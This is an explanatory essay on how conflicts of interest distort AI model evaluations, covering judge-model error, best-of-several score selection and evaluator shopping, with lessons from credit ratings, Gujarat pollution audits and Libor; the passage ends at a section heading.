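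A deliberate change to a standard is much easier to assess when the old and new versions overlap, as they did when metrologists redefined the kilogram. They discussed the change publicly for years, and the reason for it did not depend on whose weights would pass. They chose the value of the Planck constant so that the prototype's mass remained one kilogram on the day of the change, to within about 10 micrograms. Existing weights stayed valid, and measurements from before and after the change remained comparable.

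An evaluator can measure the effect of a rule change by scoring the same results under the old and new rules. This is especially useful when the party revising the rule benefits from the change, as when a developer rewrites its own safety threshold. The developer may have a good reason for the change, but outsiders can see its effect only if they know what the verdict would have been under the old threshold.

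### When an anchor runs out of range

An anchor can also stop working without changing, when models improve beyond what it can measure. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite because only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long.

Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate reliably. Suppose a model can solve exactly half of all possible 16-hour software tasks. If METR chose five at random, there would be a 37.5% chance that the model solved at least four or at most one, giving a measured success rate of at least 80% or at most 20%. Repeated runs show how consistently the model handles those five tasks but reveal little about the tasks METR did not include. Above 16 hours, the estimate mostly extends a curve that METR fitted to shorter tasks.

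The confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol already extended well into this region in June 2026. METR had enlarged the suite only that January, from 170 tasks to 228, and had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Adding longer tasks again would raise the limit, but timing three experts on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work before any model attempts it.

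A test can also be too hard for every model, as with the evaluation-design task in METR's November update, where none produced anything useful. Such a test is no better at ranking models than one they all pass, although it may become informative as they improve.

Judge models' rating scales have the same problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice containing different shares of harmful answers. A judge model then rated each version's replies to questions, such as whether it would seek more resources than a task needed, on a scale from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned). The version trained only on correct advice scored 7 on 97% of its replies.

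That score left almost no room for an improvement to register. The scale also missed a decline. A version whose training data was three-quarters harmful scored just 0.02 points lower on average when it could reason before answering, but 1.74 points lower with reasoning switched off. Kaplan attributes only part of this difference to the ceiling, since reasoning also seems to change the model's answers. In either case, an evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would have missed a large change in the model, even though the judge had stayed the same.

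### Do a constant judge's errors cancel?

If evaluators mainly want to know whether a new version is better or worse than the last, they may not need an accurate judge. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in such a comparison as long as they are the same for both versions. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high will still correctly show that someone has lost three kilograms.

The analogy holds for a score that is always off by the same amount, but judges that sort answers into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" work differently. Let p be the true share of unacceptable answers, α the share of acceptable answers that the judge wrongly rejects, and β the share of unacceptable answers that it misses. The judge then reports

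(1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

If α and β are the same for an old version with true share p₀ and a new version with true share p₁, the difference between the two reported shares is

(1 − α − β)(p₁ − p₀).

Here the errors shrink the difference by a constant factor instead of cancelling. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a true increase of 10 points appears as 7. The direction is still correct if α + β is less than 1, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that several changes also stay in proportion to one another if the factor is the same for all of them. But a developer that promised to investigate any increase of more than 8 points would miss this 10-point increase.

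In a check against answers of known quality, for example, the judge that Kaplan used for medical advice labelled every correct answer safe but only 77% of the harmful ones harmful, so α was 0 and the miss rate β was 0.23. According to this judge, the version trained entirely on harmful advice gave harmful answers to 54% of new medical questions with reasoning off. If the miss rate was the same there, the true figure was about 70%.

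Kaplan supports the claim about cancellation with a null test, in which two sets of answers from the same model show no difference on average. This is a sensible check for random noise, but it can't test the claim. Because both sets come from the same model, the true difference is zero and the judge's error rates are the same for both, so the measured difference would average zero whatever those rates were. The test leaves open whether the error rates stay the same when the model changes.

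A judge's error rate may well change when the model it judges is updated. Suppose an update makes a model more confident but leaves its accuracy at 70%. The judge accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts 10% of the old version's wrong answers and 30% of the new version's, because they sound more convincing. The model's score then rises from 73% to 79% with no change in accuracy.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a larger distortion in real data. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judge models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. In mathematics the two models were practically tied, but the judges put Gemma about 4 points behind. Because the models come from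 different companies, these results show how badly cancellation can fail, but not how often it fails between two versions of one model.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) comes closer to that case, because the models stayed the same and only the prompts varied. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. A follow-up message then either asked the model to reconsider or expressed certainty that it knew the answer. According to an automatic scorer, expressing certainty raised the share of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points. A judge model rated the same answers and found a rise of 2.3 points, which was within the margin of error, and a second judge model also found 2.3. The scorer had looked reliable in a broader check, where it agreed with the first judge model on 92% of answers. No people rated the answers, so the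 study shows that the measured effect depends on the rater, but not which figure is right. Two other comparisons between prompts kept their direction under both judge models.

Li's anchor set would not catch this problem, because the judge has not changed and its scores on the old anchors stay the same. The error comes from the new answers, which differ from the anchors in ways that affect how well the judge can assess them. A frozen anchor set can therefore show that a judge is stable even as the judge becomes less suitable for the models it has to score.

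The evaluator can instead have people label a sample of answers from each version and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. Using one set of error rates for both models requires less labeling, but in Fiedler's biology comparison it made the results worse, putting Gemma 22 to 33 points behind. Separate samples combined with a more robust method correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 14 points. Crayton recommends rating the same cases under both conditions and checking the difference directly, because a correction based on a small sample was too uncertain to use. With either approach, each new version needs its own human labels.

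## Why does the party being judged so often supply the anchor?

The developer often pays for the human labels that each new version of a model needs, and the reasons can be innocent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluation takes time, money and privileged information such as logs and access to the model. The companies that build the most advanced models hold most of this information. A hospital that uses such a model knows more about its patients than the developer does, but it rarely has the technical information needed for a thorough test.

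Expertise is also concentrated in these companies. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) expect outside assessors to recruit some technical staff from AI companies. These recruits may still own shares in a former employer and be unable to sell them yet.

Cost is another reason the party being judged often supplies the anchor. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $1 million and is worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 customers, or $5 million in total. No customer will pay $1 million for a $5,000 benefit, and each would rather read the results at someone else's expense. But a developer that expects $2 million in extra sales from a good result gains even if it pays the whole bill.

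A company with a good product also benefits when buyers trust the judge. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this as the beginning of the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection bodies. The owners benefited from accurate inspections because an explosion would wreck their premises and their association would have to pay for the damage.

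A developer has an interest in an accurate evaluation when it would bear the harm from a mistake itself. When the harm would fall on other people, it may profit more from a favourable report than from a correct one. Whether it would prefer a score that is too high or too low depends on the test. It benefits from a high score in coding, because customers want a capable model, but from a low score on a test of whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

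### Five points of control

A judged party can influence its evaluation, without anyone reporting a false number, through five decisions: who pays, who picks the evaluator, who grants access, who writes the criterion and who controls publication. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted.

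Whoever pays for an evaluation decides which questions it answers. A developer could commission ten studies of how well its model writes code and none of whether lonely users come to depend on it. Even if all ten were accurate, the public would have a lopsided picture of the model. The evaluator also knows that the developer can take the next contract elsewhere.

The choice of evaluator matters because competent people differ in strictness. Imagine five evaluators who would honestly give the same model 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78 points. A developer that has read their earlier reports can guess who is most lenient and hire her. The published score is then 8 points above the average of the five, although the evaluator did what she would have done for anyone else.

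Limits on access can hide a rare problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details of their models from evaluators and demanded results at very short notice. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with time for 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. With time for only 500, the chance is 39%. A report that the evaluator saw nothing dangerous could be true in either case, so readers need to know how many attempts she made.

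A developer that writes its own criterion can choose one defensible rule and never calculate the results under the others. METR, by contrast, published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer that controls publication can withhold unwelcome results. Kalkar and colleagues note that even evaluators whom a company doesn't pay may face restrictions on what they can report. Publishing only the best result has a large effect, and its size can be calculated.

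### The best of several scores

Let a model's true score on some test be μ. Each measurement differs from μ by a random error with standard deviation σ. The developer measures the model N times and publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a single score falls below μ + xσ with probability Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The highest score falls below that level only if all N scores do, which has probability Φ(x)^N. The expected highest score is therefore μ + cσ, with

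c = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the normal bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. For three scores this equals 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Smith and Winkler used the same case to introduce the "optimizer's curse", as *Optimizer's curse* recounts. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

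| Number of scores | Expected gain in standard deviations | Expected gain in points if σ is 10 | Chance that the lowest score is at least 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 82% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 99% |

The last row uses 27, the number of private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Each additional score increases the gain by less. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the gain at around two standard deviations for 30 options, hardly more than for 27.

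The last column applies to tests on which a developer wants a low score. If a model's true level of some dangerous ability is 60 and the threshold for extra safeguards is 50, a single test would wrongly clear the model 16% of the time. A developer that ran the test ten times and reported the lowest score would clear it 82% of the time.

The same calculation applies to ten equally good variants of a model that each take the test once. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses the case in which competing models have the same average performance and their scores build up step by step. The top-scoring model's expected lead then comes entirely from selection.

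An error of 10 points is large for a long exam. If a model answers half of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is about 1.6 points, and picking the best of ten such scores adds about 2.4 points. That can still reverse the order of two closely matched models. The errors of variants that answer the same questions also tend to be correlated, and a correlation of r multiplies the gain by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among judge models, would reduce a gain of 15.4 points to 12.0.

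Variants may also differ in quality, and then picking the highest score helps find a better model. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Someone can separate luck from real improvement by testing the chosen variant again on new questions, where the lucky part of its score disappears on average.

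### Shopping for a rater

A company can select among evaluators in the same way. Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a bond is to default, and the company selling the bond, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), an issuer typically pays an agency only if it wants the rating published, and it can ask another agency if it dislikes the rating. The paper quotes a former president of Moody's, one of the three main agencies, who acknowledged that issuers did a lot of this shopping and that the market could not see which agencies had looked at a deal without getting the job.

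Letting issuers choose which ratings to publish can distort the published ratings even if no agency is biased. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Skreta and Veldkamp assume that every agency gives an unbiased forecast, and ask why ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They answer that the assets had become more complex. Agencies mostly agree on a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several, but their unbiased ratings differ more when an asset is hard to assess. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of three is on average 0.85 points too high, and if they have a standard deviation of 10 points, it is 8.5 points too high.

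This is a concern for AI because evaluators can disagree far more about whether a model is dangerous than about how many exam questions it got right. A developer that consults several evaluators could then gain the most by shopping for a favorable one on the questions that matter most for safety.

Readers could in principle protect themselves if they knew how many ratings a company had bought. If it bought three and published one, they could assume that the other two were worse. A company with a middling second rating would then publish it to show that it was not terrible, and would eventually publish the third for the same reason. Economists call this unravelling. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* shows that it breaks down if the company's contacts with rating agencies are secret, because investors can't tell whether a missing rating was bad or never existed. Companies then disclose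 selectively even if investors understand their incentives. Readers of an AI evaluation would therefore need to know how many evaluators the developer approached, as well as what the published report found.

### Can reputation keep an evaluator honest?

Rating agencies have long answered worries about conflicts of interest by pointing to their reputation. If investors catch an agency inflating ratings, it will lose their trust and then its customers. The same argument applies to AI evaluators, and a small calculation shows when it works.

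Let L be all the income that an evaluator expects in future and G the part of it that comes from one client. The client will leave if it gets an unfavourable report. If the evaluator writes an honest report, it loses the client and keeps L − G. If it inflates the result, it keeps everything unless someone finds out, which happens with probability q and costs it all its business. Its expected income is then (1 − q)L. Inflating the result therefore pays if

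G > qL.

Suppose an evaluator expects $20 million of future income from twenty equal clients, and would lose all of it if caught inflating a result. Disappointing one client would cost it $1 million. If the chance of being caught is 20%, inflating has an expected cost of $4 million, so the evaluator does better by being honest. If the same income comes from two equal clients, disappointing one would cost $10 million. The expected cost of inflating is still $4 million, because the chance of being caught hasn't changed, so the evaluator now does better by inflating.

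Dividing both sides by L shows that an evaluator has a financial reason to inflate a result if the client's share of the evaluator's future income is greater than the chance of detection. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample of subprime mortgage securities, bonds backed by loans to risky borrowers, in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business, an average of 6.7% each. If an agency earned all its income from such deals, it would have a financial reason to inflate a rating for the average arranger whenever the chance of detection was below 6.7%.

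Bolton and colleagues derive a similar condition from a model in which an agency compares its fee with the expected damage to its reputation. An agency that privately concludes that an investment is bad is right with probability e, and a bad investment defaults with probability p. If every default exposed the inflated rating, the chance of detection would be e × p, or 9% with 90% accuracy and a 10% default rate. Bolton and colleagues concede that investors could not in practice identify every inflated rating after a default, so the true chance would be lower.

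The model also includes both sophisticated investors, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting investors, who take ratings at face value. Only trusting investors will pay more for an investment because of an inflated rating. The more of them there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it. Ratings inflation is therefore more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults reveal the inflation.

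Adding a second rating agency doesn't necessarily help. Two honest agencies can provide more information than one, but they also let the issuer choose which rating to publish. Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of conditions, a market with two agencies works less well than a market with one. Anyone who proposes to make AI evaluation more reliable by licensing more evaluators would need to explain how to stop developers from choosing among their results.

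*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models how a rating agency behaves as its reputation changes over time. Concern for reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates ratings. As Bolton and colleagues explain, the agency may first build trust with accurate ratings and then use that trust to sell inflated ones. A long record of honest reports is therefore weaker evidence about the next report than it seems, particularly if the next report is worth much more money.

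Not all economists accept that payment by the issuer is the main problem. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound, though some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy. They put more emphasis on regulators' reliance on ratings, which could weaken the reputation argument. If the law requires a bond or an AI model to have a certificate, companies will go on buying certificates even from an evaluator that nobody trusts, so an evaluator caught giving unsound ratings loses less business.

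The two sides disagree about how much an evaluator has to lose and how likely it is to get caught, and both can vary from one evaluation to another. If an evaluator exaggerates a public model's coding score, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test within days. A mistaken verdict that a model could not help a terrorist is much harder to expose, because it may go untested for years. Reputation should therefore do more to keep evaluators honest on ordinary benchmarks than on the most serious safety judgements.

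AI evaluators also have few potential clients. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on them. METR is less financially dependent because philanthropy pays for most of its work, much as income from other business protects the agency in Mathis and colleagues' model. But a developer can refuse METR access to its next model, which would leave METR with little to evaluate. G in the inequality can stand for access as well as fees.

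### Bias that evaluators do not notice

The reputation argument depends on evaluators knowing when they are inflating a result. Some rating analysts did doubt their work. Bolton and colleagues quote one who wrote in 2007 that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Fear of exposure might restrain someone like that, but it would do less to restrain people who sincerely believe their favourable verdict is correct.

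Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals such as auditors, who check companies' financial accounts, are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They call their theory "moral seduction". The conflict is part of an auditor's job because, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out, companies hire and pay their own auditors and can fire them. The American accountants' code of ethics, which the article quotes, forbids members to "knowingly" misrepresent facts, so an auditor who has persuaded herself that a doubtful figure is acceptable does not break it.

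Experiments support part of this theory. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's judgements shifted easily when they were affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said and that a fine for lying would not have helped much.

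A person evaluating an AI model makes many decisions that such a bias could affect. She may have to decide whether a strange solution counts as cheating, whether a crash was the model's fault or whether a vague answer is close enough. In a test of 100 tasks with ten borderline cases, resolving seven of them in the model's favour instead of five raises its score by 2 points. Each decision may look reasonable to a colleague who reviews it. Hiding the developer's identity would make it harder to favour a client, but the evaluator may recognise the model from its style, and she will know whose model it is if she works inside the developer's offices.

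### Who else would supply an anchor?

Money from the developer is only one source of bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's result is about affiliation, so it could apply equally to someone who works for a rival or volunteers for a campaign.

A rival developer has the expertise to find faults that others would miss and a strong incentive to look for them. It also has an incentive to publish the worst of several scores and to choose tests that favor its own model. Averaging its result with the developer's would not reliably give the right answer. If the developer publishes the best of ten scores, the rival publishes the worst of three, and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the midpoint will be about 3.5 points too high on average. And when a regulator is deciding how strict a test should be for the whole industry, rivals may agree that it should be easy.

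Insurers look more promising, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk and may lose customers if they overestimate it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to AI companies that undergo credible outside assessments. But the two also note that potential AI risks are global and systemic, unlike the more localised risks of the car industry, and that clear liability laws would have to come first. An insurer also has no financial reason to estimate losses it won't have to pay for, whether because they exceed the policy's limit or because nobody can sue over them. If a policy pays at most $100 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million accident.

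A government can demand access that a private evaluator cannot, but it may want its country's companies to succeed or its armed forces to use their models. It might judge a foreign model more harshly than a domestic one. It could also become much stricter after an accident that embarrassed it, even if the accident revealed little about other models.

Campaigners and the charitable foundations that fund safety research can have the opposite bias from developers. An organisation that exists to warn of a danger will find it harder to raise money if the danger turns out to be small. Its researchers may also get more attention for an alarming result than for an uneventful one. Selection can then produce false alarms without any dishonesty. If researchers run 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give one.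 Reporting only that test would mislead readers as much as reporting only a developer's best score.

Philanthropic support is also unpredictable and insufficient, according to Koivula and Tlaie. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one foundation may hesitate to publish a result the foundation would dislike, much as it might with a single large client.

Interested parties also supply evidence about the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, bodies that a government would license to check AI systems against set requirements. The figure may well be accurate, but Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, commissioned the survey. Kalkar and the three co-authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their proposal to extend independent evaluation from catastrophic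 risks to everyday uses of AI would create more work for their field.

This doesn't make the proposal wrong. Kalkar and colleagues also recognise the danger of ideological capture, in which evaluators' own views determine which risks count. They therefore want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, and evaluators to apply them. This would stop an evaluator from expanding its own mandate, but it would give more influence to whoever can persuade the lawmakers.

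A bias towards finding danger is probably easier to correct than one towards finding safety, at least when the claim is specific. If a campaign group says that a model gave instructions for making a particular poison, the developer has the model, the logs and a strong motive to show that the claim is false. Few outsiders can check a developer's claim that its unreleased model cannot give such instructions. But a developer cannot disprove a vague warning that its model might become dangerous in some unspecified way, however many tests it runs.

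## What happened in other fields when the judged paid the judge or set the baseline?

In some industries older than AI, researchers have compared what a paid judge reported with the actual conditions. The clearest comparison comes from pollution audits in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An audit team visits in three different seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, though the system had safeguards on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

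Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering the 2009 and 2010 audits at 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The experiment randomly assigned 233 plants to the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without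 warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the study, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of control plants. The auditors of control plants did not know this could happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers therefore had reference readings for both groups that came from neither the plants nor their auditors.

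Auditors working under the old system reported that 93% of the control plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They put 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

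Part of this gap could be innocent, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its filters properly on the day, whereas the colleges came unannounced. But advance notice doesn't explain why so many readings landed just under the limit. Auditors also gave notice to the treatment plants, where the gap was much smaller.

Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings for plants in the treatment group just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

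Some audit firms worked in the treatment and control groups at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that its readings were 18 points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants. The same firm gave different reports depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would check, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

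Pollution also fell at the plants in the treatment group. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations below the level at the control plants. At plants that discharged without further treatment, the standard deviation for one common measure of organic waste in water was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. But the estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty control plants. It drops to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

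Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

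The experiment measured the effect of the whole package compared with the old system. The contributions of the four parts can't be separated because every treatment plant received them together, as the sample was too small to test them one at a time. There is weaker evidence for two of the parts. Reported pollution at the treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors at control plants also reported more accurately after the colleges had recently checked one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have changed at the same time.

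There is no separate estimate for random assignment or for the central pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no repeat checks could keep the money and still invent readings. Repeat checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. A pooled fund for AI evaluation would copy only one of the four parts, so the Gujarat result doesn't show that it would cut false reports by 80%. Funds raised for the study also financed the Gujarat pool, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would keep paying into one.

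Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, since the colleges and the auditors might eventually collude.

### When rating agencies began to charge issuers

Researchers changed who paid in Gujarat, but in the American bond market the rating agencies made the change themselves. Investors paid for credit ratings until 1970, when Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the same bond could have one rating paid for by its issuer and another by investors.

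Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference in timing. They compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A recession or a general change in borrowers' quality would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's.

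Jiang and colleagues estimate the average rise at 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That lowered the interest on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. They found the rise only among bonds that probably brought the agency higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, where one would expect the conflict of interest to be strongest.

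This evidence is weaker than an experiment because there was only one switch to study. If S&P also changed its methods in 1974, the effect of that change would look like an effect of the fees. The ratings used for comparison are also just opinions, from an agency that issuers were already paying, so they can show that S&P became more generous but not that its new ratings were wrong.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) compared ratings with what later happened to the companies and reached a more favourable conclusion. An issuer that has a contract with an agency has a reason to share private information with it, which the agency can use to give a better-informed rating. After the change, the agencies that charged issuers became relatively more accurate and timely in predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher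 future profits. Bonsall therefore interprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information.

However, better information alone would not normally raise the average rating, since it should reveal bad news about some companies and good news about others. It would raise the average if the old ratings had been too cautious, which is consistent with the higher profits, or if companies mainly passed on good news. The concentration among riskier bonds and those with higher fees doesn't settle the question either, because private information may be especially useful for bonds that are hard to judge.

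Both studies could be right. S&P could have become better at telling safe bonds from risky ones while rating its best customers too generously, just as a teacher who gets to know her pupils may rank them more accurately and still mark all of them half a grade too high. To find out, one would have to compare default rates among the bonds whose ratings rose with default rates among bonds that had the same rating before the change.

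More recent evidence suggests that the amount of business at stake does affect ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more about companies that were likely to bring the issuer-paid agency more business. But having investors pay does not guarantee a neutral rating. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants a high yield may want a high rating too. The buyer and the seller then both benefit from a generous rating, and the losses may fall on someone else.

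### Libor

The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or Libor, was supposed to show how much it cost large banks to borrow from one another. Banks used it to set the payments on loans and derivatives. According to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' own trade body, administered it for ten currencies and fifteen lengths of loan.

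Every working day, a panel of banks estimated their own borrowing costs. Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR convictions* gives the question each bank had to answer: at what rate could it borrow just before 11 a.m., in a reasonable market size, if it asked other banks for offers and then accepted one? A bank could answer without having borrowed anything that day.

The administrator discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest. The table applies this rule to an invented panel of eight banks, with rates in per cent.

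| Bank | Honest estimates | Bank C aims high | Every bank goes 0.30 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 (discarded) | 2.00 (discarded) | 1.70 (discarded) |
| B | 2.02 (discarded) | 2.02 (discarded) | 1.72 (discarded) |
| C | 2.04 | 2.15 (discarded) | 1.74 |
| D | 2.05 | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| E | 2.06 | 2.06 | 1.76 |
| F | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| G | 2.10 (discarded) | 2.10 | 1.80 (discarded) |
| H | 2.20 (discarded) | 2.20 (discarded) | 1.90 (discarded) |
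| Published rate | 2.0575 | 2.0725 | 1.7575 |

Bank C raises the published rate by 0.015 percentage points even though the administrator discards its submission, because bank G's higher submission takes its place in the average. On a three-month contract for $10 billion, that is worth $375,000. C gains nothing more by submitting 5% instead of 2.15%, so discarding the extremes limits what one bank can do alone. It offers much less protection against a group. If C, D and E all submit 2.50%, one of their three submissions stays in the average and the rate rises to 2.22%.

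A bank whose traders held such contracts therefore had a motive to push the rate up on some days and down on others. The second motive was always to answer low, because the administrator published each bank's answer, and a high one could suggest that other banks thought the bank was in trouble. During the financial crisis, this gave every weak bank a reason to understate its borrowing costs. Discarding the extremes doesn't correct for this, because if every bank answers 0.30 points lower, as in the last column, the result also falls by 0.30 points.

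In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million after British and American authorities found that it had submitted false rates for both reasons. The British government then asked Martin Wheatley, a senior financial regulator, to review the system. In HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published*, Wheatley called the system broken but "not beyond repair". He chose to reform the rate rather than replace it because so many contracts depended on it that a quick change risked financial instability and many lawsuits.

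His ten-point plan took the administration of Libor away from the bankers' association and made submitting a rate a regulated activity. Banks would have to support their estimates with records of actual transactions, and the administrator would stop publishing rates for currencies and loan lengths with too few transactions. The UK government (2012) accepted every recommendation and moved to make manipulating Libor a criminal offence.

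Wheatley also recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's answer. Immediate publication let outsiders spot an odd figure, but it also gave a bank a motive to hide its weakness. After a delay, outsiders could still check the figures, but the news about a bank's health would be old.

The requirement for transaction records showed that banks no longer borrowed from one another in this way very often, a problem that better supervision couldn't solve. In a 2017 speech, Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that about a dozen banks submitted estimates for one Libor rate every working day, but together had made only fifteen transactions of the relevant kind in all of 2016. He announced that the authority would not compel banks to continue submitting estimates after 2021. Libor was phased out in 2023, according to the financial news service IFR.

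Libor's main replacements come from transactions in much busier markets. The Bank of England calculates SONIA from overnight loans in sterling, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates SOFR from overnight loans secured by US government bonds. Someone who wants to move either rate has to lose money by lending or borrowing large sums at bad prices, whereas a false estimate for Libor cost nothing. Regulators gained an anchor that is harder to manipulate partly by giving up on the quantity that banks had been estimating. The new rates cover a single night, so users have to compound them to get a rate for three months. SOFR also reflects little about the health of banks, because a lender who holds government bonds as security has little reason to worry about the borrower going bankrupt.

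### Two traders and a range of honest answers

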